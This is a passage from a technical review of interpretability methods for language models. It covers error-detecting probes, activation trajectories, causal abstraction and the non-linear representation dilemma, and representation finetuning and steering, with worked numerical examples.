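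A stricter test would add the same vector when the column sum ends in 6. If the vector represents a larger carry, the answer should change from 7 to 8, whereas a vector that only favours 5 over 4 shouldn't have this effect. Layer 24 would be a good place to try this, because probes for the column sum and the true digit first become accurate there. The digit doesn't appear in the logit lens until about layer 30.

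Wen and colleagues also present an automatic correction as causal evidence. If no carry within 0.1 of the estimated Φ could explain the model's digit, they replace it with one computed by adding the predicted column sum and the predicted carry. Since this rule changes the output and not the activation, it can't show what the model uses. It raised the share of completely correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. With no tolerance, it fixed more wrong digits but changed so many correct ones that the share fell to 23.2%. The rule fixed 96 of 657 off-by-one errors (15%) and 12 of 48 others (25%), so it wasn't especially good at fixing the errors the theory explains. On Qwen3-8B, replacing digits with a true-answer probe's predictions worked better, giving 64.4% completely correct answers against 57.1%.

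### Changes between layers

*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each layer's activation from the next layer's, which leaves only what the next layer added. Information that stays the same, such as which word the token is, cancels out. If one activation goes from (5, 1) to (5, 3) and another from (9, 1) to (9, 3), both change by (0, 2). A small network takes these changes in order and predicts whether an answer is right. The paper also tests simpler measures, such as the size of the changes and how sharply they turn, but these worked inconsistently across tasks and models. Wrong answers therefore have no simple sign such as faster movement.

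Subtraction can also remove useful information. An activation that goes from (5, −3) to (5, −1) changes by (0, 2) as well, but if a positive second coordinate marks a right answer, it ends on the wrong side. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) therefore adds two kinds of information about position. The *direction* part scales activations from six layers to length 1. The *region* part replaces the activations at the answer's last token with the nearest of 128 learned reference points. In principle, the changes already contain most of this information, since they add up to the last activation minus the first, but the network evidently uses position better when it receives it directly.

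The model reads a question with each of several supplied answers, and the detector picks the answer with the highest score. It doesn't examine mistakes the model makes while reasoning. The researchers trained the detector on one multiple-choice benchmark at a time, then tested it on seven others. The benchmarks cover subjects such as school science and everyday situations. The table shows the detector's average accuracy on the seven test benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B.

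| Training benchmark | Linear probe, one layer | Changes only | Changes and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1% | 63.2% | 75.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0% | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0% | 60.8% | 70.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1% | 65.7% | 72.7% |
| Social IQa | 55.3% | 62.6% | 72.0% |
| HellaSwag | 45.6% | 58.2% | 66.7% |

The full detector also beat both baselines on two larger models and on four tests of factual errors. On three of those four tests, however, choosing the answer to which Llama assigned the highest probability outperformed the detector by 5 to 14 points.

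Position seems to matter more than movement on most of these tasks. On ARC-Challenge, a version that scored each part separately reached 59.4% with the changes alone, 73.2% with the direction part and 75.1% with all three parts together. The changes did best of the three on VitaminC, where the task is to judge whether evidence supports a claim. The linear probe used only one layer, so a nonlinear probe on the same six layers would be a fairer baseline for judging the value of movement.

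#### Which alternatives the tests exclude

Question difficulty can't explain these results, because the detector compares answers to the same question. Extra capacity doesn't explain them either, since a version that used only the changes improved little when it was four times as wide. The detector's internal summaries also revealed very little about an answer's wording.

Their check on answer length is less conclusive. Choosing the shortest answer scored below chance on every benchmark they kept, but a score far below chance can also be a sign that length predicts correctness. On ARC-Challenge the score was 9.8%, against 25% for guessing, perhaps because right answers there tend to be longer or because ties counted as failures. Testing the longest answer too would help to distinguish these explanations, and hiding the question would show whether right answers are recognisable without it.

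The study includes no intervention on the model, so its evidence is entirely predictive. Correctness was easiest to predict from position in the middle third of the layers, but this result doesn't identify a faulty step or the layer that caused it.

### Directions that differ between tasks

Linear probes trained to detect a model's errors on one task often fail on others, which is evidence against a single general error signal. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were right on seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and school mathematics. The probes transferred fairly well between similar tasks but poorly between dissimilar ones, such as factual questions and mathematics.

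Most pairs of probes in Qwen2.5-7B had a cosine below 0.5, which still allows an angle as small as 60°, so "orthogonal" overstates the result. Two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The probes for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a cosine above 0.7. As with steering vectors, a low cosine alone doesn't show that two probes differ in substance, so it would help to measure the cosine between two probes trained on separate samples of the same task.

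The transfer tests are better evidence. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task, and so did the best combination of the six separate directions. A mixture of nonlinear probes did no better than a linear probe. But a single linear probe trained on all seven tasks did almost as well as the seven specialised probes, and so did a probe made by adding up their weights. One direction can therefore work for many tasks without reflecting a common signal, because it can be a sum of several task-specific directions.

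Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found cosines of at most 0.31 between difference-of-means directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. The science direction helped on most other knowledge tests but lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points on HellaSwag, which asks for plausible continuations. It also did not help models choose among their own answers to trivia questions. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the different answer format, but the questions were also different.

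The trajectory detector's success across benchmarks doesn't contradict these findings, since all its tests used supplied answers and none was mainly arithmetic. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) suggests that even within one task, the signal for a correct outcome differs between types of reasoning step, such as planning and recalling a fact, which would make a single linear probe a poor fit.

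### Difficulty and the model's own knowledge

Azizian and colleagues compared answers to different questions, so their probes could succeed partly by recognising hard questions. Liu's probes for medical errors have the same limitation. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found that under standard evaluation, probes on other models' activations predicted a model's correctness about as well as probes on the model's own activations. Such probes may mostly detect what is hard for models in general. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 points over features of the prompt and a rough difficulty category.

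Familiarity is a related explanation. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, regardless of whether the answer is true. They identified a class of false answers whose activations largely overlap with those of true ones.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used logic problems to test whether a probe detects more than difficulty. The model runs its layers four times for each token, and the probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. On 1,164 questions, simple features of the question and the model's confidence predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher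 in 74% of 73 pairs, so it detected more than difficulty. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, which suggests that much of the signal was visible in the text. Kirin also tried steering along probe directions and running the layers more times on questions that seemed hard, but neither improved the answers.

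## Random networks that can be matched to any algorithm

Wen and colleagues could predict which digits a model would get wrong, but this didn't show that the model adds the way they proposed. *Causal abstraction* can test such a proposal. Researchers write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, match each variable to some part of the network, and make the same change to a variable and its matching part. If the network carries out the algorithm, it should then give the same output as the algorithm does. But if the matching may be nonlinear, the test becomes much too easy, because a flexible enough map can make a network with random weights pass.

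### Swapping one variable by hand

A common example is the *hierarchical equality* task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One natural algorithm computes L, which is 1 if the left pair matches and 0 otherwise, and computes R the same way for the right pair. It then answers "yes" if L = R.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network that carries out this algorithm. In a simplified version, the four inputs are each 0 or 1, and the first layer has four units:

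a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), a₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), a₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), a₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The sum a₁ + a₂ is 0 if the left pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and a₃ + a₄ does the same for the right pair. The rest of the network compares the two sums and outputs "yes" if they are equal.

To test whether a₁ and a₂ together represent L, we run the network on one input, the *base*, but set these two units to the values they take on another input, the *source*.

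| | Inputs | a₁, a₂ | a₃, a₄ | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Base after the swap | | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

This is an interchange intervention, and it gives the same result in the network and the algorithm. Each input gives "no" by itself, so the "yes" can't come from copying the source's answer.

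Swapping a₁ alone would not always work. If the source's left pair were 0, 1, the mismatch would appear in a₂ instead. Copying a₁ would then change nothing, although the algorithm's answer would become "yes". Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Guessing would score about 50% on this task.

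### Learning which coordinates to swap

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Suppose a network codes L and R as 1 or −1 and stores them in a plane rotated by 45°, so that

h = ((L − R)/√2, (L + R)/√2).

A base with L = 1 and R = −1 has the activation (1.41, 0), and a source with L = −1 and R = 1 has (−1.41, 0). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base turns the base into the source, which changes both variables. To change only L, we have to undo the base's rotation to get (1, −1), replace the 1 with the source's −1, and rotate back to get (0, −1.41).

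*Distributed alignment search*, which Geiger introduced earlier with other colleagues, learns such a rotation. The researchers choose how many rotated coordinates should stand for each variable and freeze the network. They adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues recount that, in a network trained on hierarchical equality, no grouping of individual units matched the algorithm with L and R, but rotated coordinates did.

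The general recipe maps an activation h to φ(h), replaces selected coordinates with those of φ(hₛ), where hₛ is the source's activation, and maps the result back with φ⁻¹. The map φ must be invertible. If it is a rotation, φ(h) = Qh, the recipe simplifies to

h′ = h + QᵀDQ(hₛ − h),

where D keeps the selected coordinates and sets the others to zero. This is the linear replacement described earlier, with QᵀDQ as the projection P. The shift depends only on the difference between the source and the base.

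A nonlinear φ removes this restriction, so the map can do some of the computation itself. Another circuit from Geiger and colleagues stores L in one unit and the final answer Y in another. Its output depends only on Y, so L is an unused copy, like t in the earlier example. The circuit doesn't store R, but we can recover it from L and Y, because R is 1 exactly when L = Y. The map φ(L, Y) = (L, R) is therefore invertible.

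Suppose L = 1 and Y = 0, which means R = 0. Changing L to 0 in the new coordinates gives (0, 0). To map this back, φ⁻¹ has to compare L with R and, because they are equal, set Y to 1. The output changes as the algorithm requires, but only because φ⁻¹ overwrites the stored answer. Changing L directly in the circuit would have had no effect on the output.

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) analyse a similar map. In its new coordinates, the instruction "set the first variable to 0" becomes "copy the second variable into the first". They prove that the only invertible changes of coordinates that always preserve the match between groups of coordinates and concepts are those that transform each group separately and then possibly reorder the coordinates. Every other change breaks at least one match, though it may preserve others.

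### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ may be any invertible map, some φ will perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. They assume that:

- there are only countably many possible inputs, as with text;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
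- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it;
- the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a coordinate to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The equality task with four binary inputs shows how the proof works. We can read each of the 16 possible inputs as a binary number, so the base from the table, 1101, is 13 and the source, 1011, is 11. Let φ map the natural activation for input n to the code (n, n). The first coordinate will stand for L, and the second is the spare.

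Copying the first coordinate from the source to the base gives the code (11, 13). No natural activation has this code, so we can choose its value under φ⁻¹. The code identifies both inputs, so we can work out that the algorithm outputs "yes" after this swap. We therefore define φ⁻¹ to return any unused activation that makes the rest of the network output "yes". Doing the same for the other 239 mixed codes makes every swap succeed.

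Another algorithm has the first input, x₁, as its only intermediate variable. In this example, x₁ is 1 in both the base and the source, so copying it changes nothing and the answer should stay "no". We can match this algorithm too by having φ⁻¹ return a "no" activation for (11, 13). The same network then perfectly matches two algorithms that give different answers for the same swap. In each case, φ⁻¹ contains a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to turn a suitable activation into "yes" or "no".

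The proof extends this to infinitely many inputs with a counting argument similar to the one Mishra and colleagues used for steered activations. Small changes to a suitable activation leave the output the same, so uncountably many activations lead to each output. Since there are only countably many codes, an unused activation is always available.

Most of the assumptions are plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding. Some models may have tokens that no activation can make the most likely, but this seems to be rare. The last assumption is that the network solves the task. Random networks don't, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the evidence about them comes from experiments.

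### Matching untrained networks

For the nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues used *reversible networks*. These split their input into two halves and add to each half a function of the other, so subtraction can undo every step exactly. They first tested these maps on hierarchical equality, using small networks with three layers of 16 units and objects made of four numbers each.

In a trained network, linear maps matched the algorithm with L and R much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, but nonlinear maps matched it almost perfectly at every layer. The apparent difference between layers therefore depended on the kind of map, and the linear result alone does not show that L and R are no longer available as separate variables at the third layer. At the first layer of a network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% in the best of five runs.

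In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r each state whether two objects are equal. They trained the first network to compute the two brackets and combine them with "or", and the second to use the equivalent formula "q and (p or r)". At the layer trained to hold the variables, linear maps matched the algorithm each network had learned perfectly, but matched the other one only about 75% of the time in the first network and 65% in the second. Nonlinear maps matched both algorithms almost perfectly in both networks, so their accuracy did not show which algorithm each network had learned.

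#### Language models with random weights

The language-model test used a task called *indirect object identification*. If a text says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The scoring compared only the two names, so guessing would again get about 50%.

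Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. When the models had random weights, nonlinear maps reached 100% at every size. A model with random weights can't do the task, but its activations still differ from one prompt to another. The map can presumably use these differences to identify the right name, then produce an activation that makes the model favour it.

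Training lowered the score in the two smallest models, which never learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of such small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which would make it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

In the largest model, simpler maps could achieve a good match as training progressed. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, even before training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with four layers did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps became nearly perfect only once training was complete. Their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own.

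This pattern suggests that the map needs to compute less of the task as the model learns more. It also makes linear maps seem better for finding out what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too.

### Replies to the dilemma

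The *non-linear representation dilemma* is that linear maps may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps can find variables that the network doesn't use. Probing has a similar problem because a powerful probe can learn the task itself, which Hewitt and Liang addressed with control tasks. Intervening on the network was supposed to avoid this problem, but a learned map φ reintroduces it because φ can also learn the task.

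#### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still hold that a network implements an algorithm if some allowed invertible map matches the two. Such a match gives control over the network, since each change to the algorithm's variables corresponds to a change in the activations with a known result. But they argue that a match explains the network's behaviour only if it helps to predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, if a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by using L and R, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows.

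They add that the maps in the theorem are hard to find in practice, and that even reversible networks could not learn them. But when Sutter and colleagues tested three algorithms on the equality task, reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for two of them. The networks failed only on the algorithm whose variable is the first object itself, where accuracy stayed near 50%. There they could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not the full set of 1.28 million, which suggests that they were too small.

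#### New inputs

The best evidence for a test based on new inputs comes from the language models. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could reuse names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map no longer worked on the random model, evidently because it had learned something about particular names. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still reached 100%, and a linear map did fairly well.

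However, the kind of new input matters. The inputs in the "and/or" experiment were also new, but they came from the same random process as the training inputs, and the maps still matched the wrong algorithm. So a high score on fresh samples doesn't show that the trained model uses the proposed algorithm. Success with new names doesn't show this either, because the experiment didn't test a rival algorithm on the same names.

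A more demanding test would use a match to predict the network's mistakes. Geiger and colleagues cite work that did something similar with linear maps, predicting whether a model would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

#### Simpler maps

Restricting φ to rotations or other linear maps blocks the proof, because a linear map can't store an arbitrary table of answers. This restriction also worked well in the "and/or" experiment. But in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that linear maps can also produce false matches. They start with a language model that has an extra unit recording whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. No later computation uses this unit.

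Suppose a model's activation is (g, n), where g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the verb is "are" if n is positive and "is" if n is negative. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5). Suppose also that a linear map selects the direction halfway between the two axes. Copying the component along this direction from the woman's sentence to the man's adds (1, 1). The result is (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes "are". The subject's gender seems to control whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses g.

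In this example, copying the component between two sentences about women leaves the verb as "is", while the false rule requires "are". Tests should therefore include pairs in which the proposed variable has the same value. The same study also found such *parasite features* in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

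Another option is to allow nonlinear maps but prefer the simplest one that works. This is consistent with the fall in the required map complexity during training, but it doesn't determine how large a gain in accuracy justifies an extra layer. Researchers have tried several such compromises between accuracy and complexity for probes, and Sutter and colleagues note that none resolved the question.

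#### Random-network controls

Researchers can also train the same kind of map on a network with random weights and compare the scores. The results on indirect object identification show why this comparison is necessary. A score of 100% on a trained model is no evidence that the model uses the algorithm if the same kind of map also scores 100% on a random network.

The difference between the two scores is harder to interpret. It was negative in the smallest language models, where the maps did better before training than after. A clearly positive difference isn't proof either, because a parasite feature could score well on the trained model and badly on the random one. This could happen because a trained model has directions that change its output in predictable ways, such as the one for singular and plural verbs, that a random model may lack.

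### Maps for correction

If the aim is to correct errors, it matters less that the map does some of the work. *Representation finetuning*, or ReFT, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes this its purpose. It freezes the model and trains a small intervention on its activations to improve performance on a task. In the main version,

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh),

where R has a few perpendicular rows of length 1. ReFT removes the part of h that lies along these rows and puts Wh + b in its place. Distributed alignment search would instead take the replacement from a source input. ReFT computes it from h, so it needs no source that already has the right value.

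One row is enough for the earlier example of two classes with the same mean. If R = (0, 1), W = (−1, 0) and b = 0, the formula sends (x, y) to (x, −x), the map that corrected both errors without causing damage. This version of ReFT is linear because it only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. With 64 rows, it could provide the linear comparison missing from Liu's test of the nonlinear adapter. That adapter gained 2.8 points on medical questions.

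An invertible nonlinear map can also serve for steering. INNSteer, which Nguyen and Le (2026) introduced in *Beyond Linear Activation Steering*, learns a φ that makes the examples of a behaviour easier to separate, adds a fixed vector v there, and maps the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αv).

For example, φ(x, y) = (x − y², y) is invertible. Adding (0, 1) to φ(h) shifts h by (2y + 1, 1), which is (3, 1) when y = 1 and (−1, 1) when y = −1, so the same vector moves different activations in different directions. Curveball steering is similar but has only an approximate inverse.

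Nguyen and Le report better control of behavioural traits than with linear, transport-based and other nonlinear methods across several model families and sizes, with text that stayed mostly fluent. This is evidence that the map is useful, but it doesn't show that the model itself represents the traits in the coordinates φ provides, because φ was trained to produce coordinates that make steering easier.

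The theorem doesn't provide a way to correct errors, because its proof builds φ from a table of right answers. A learned map has to work on questions whose answers it hasn't seen, so the relevant measure is its net gain on those questions. If it succeeds, the random-network control can still help explain why. A map that corrected a random model equally well would have learned to do the task itself, but one that worked only on the trained model would probably be using something that model had learned.
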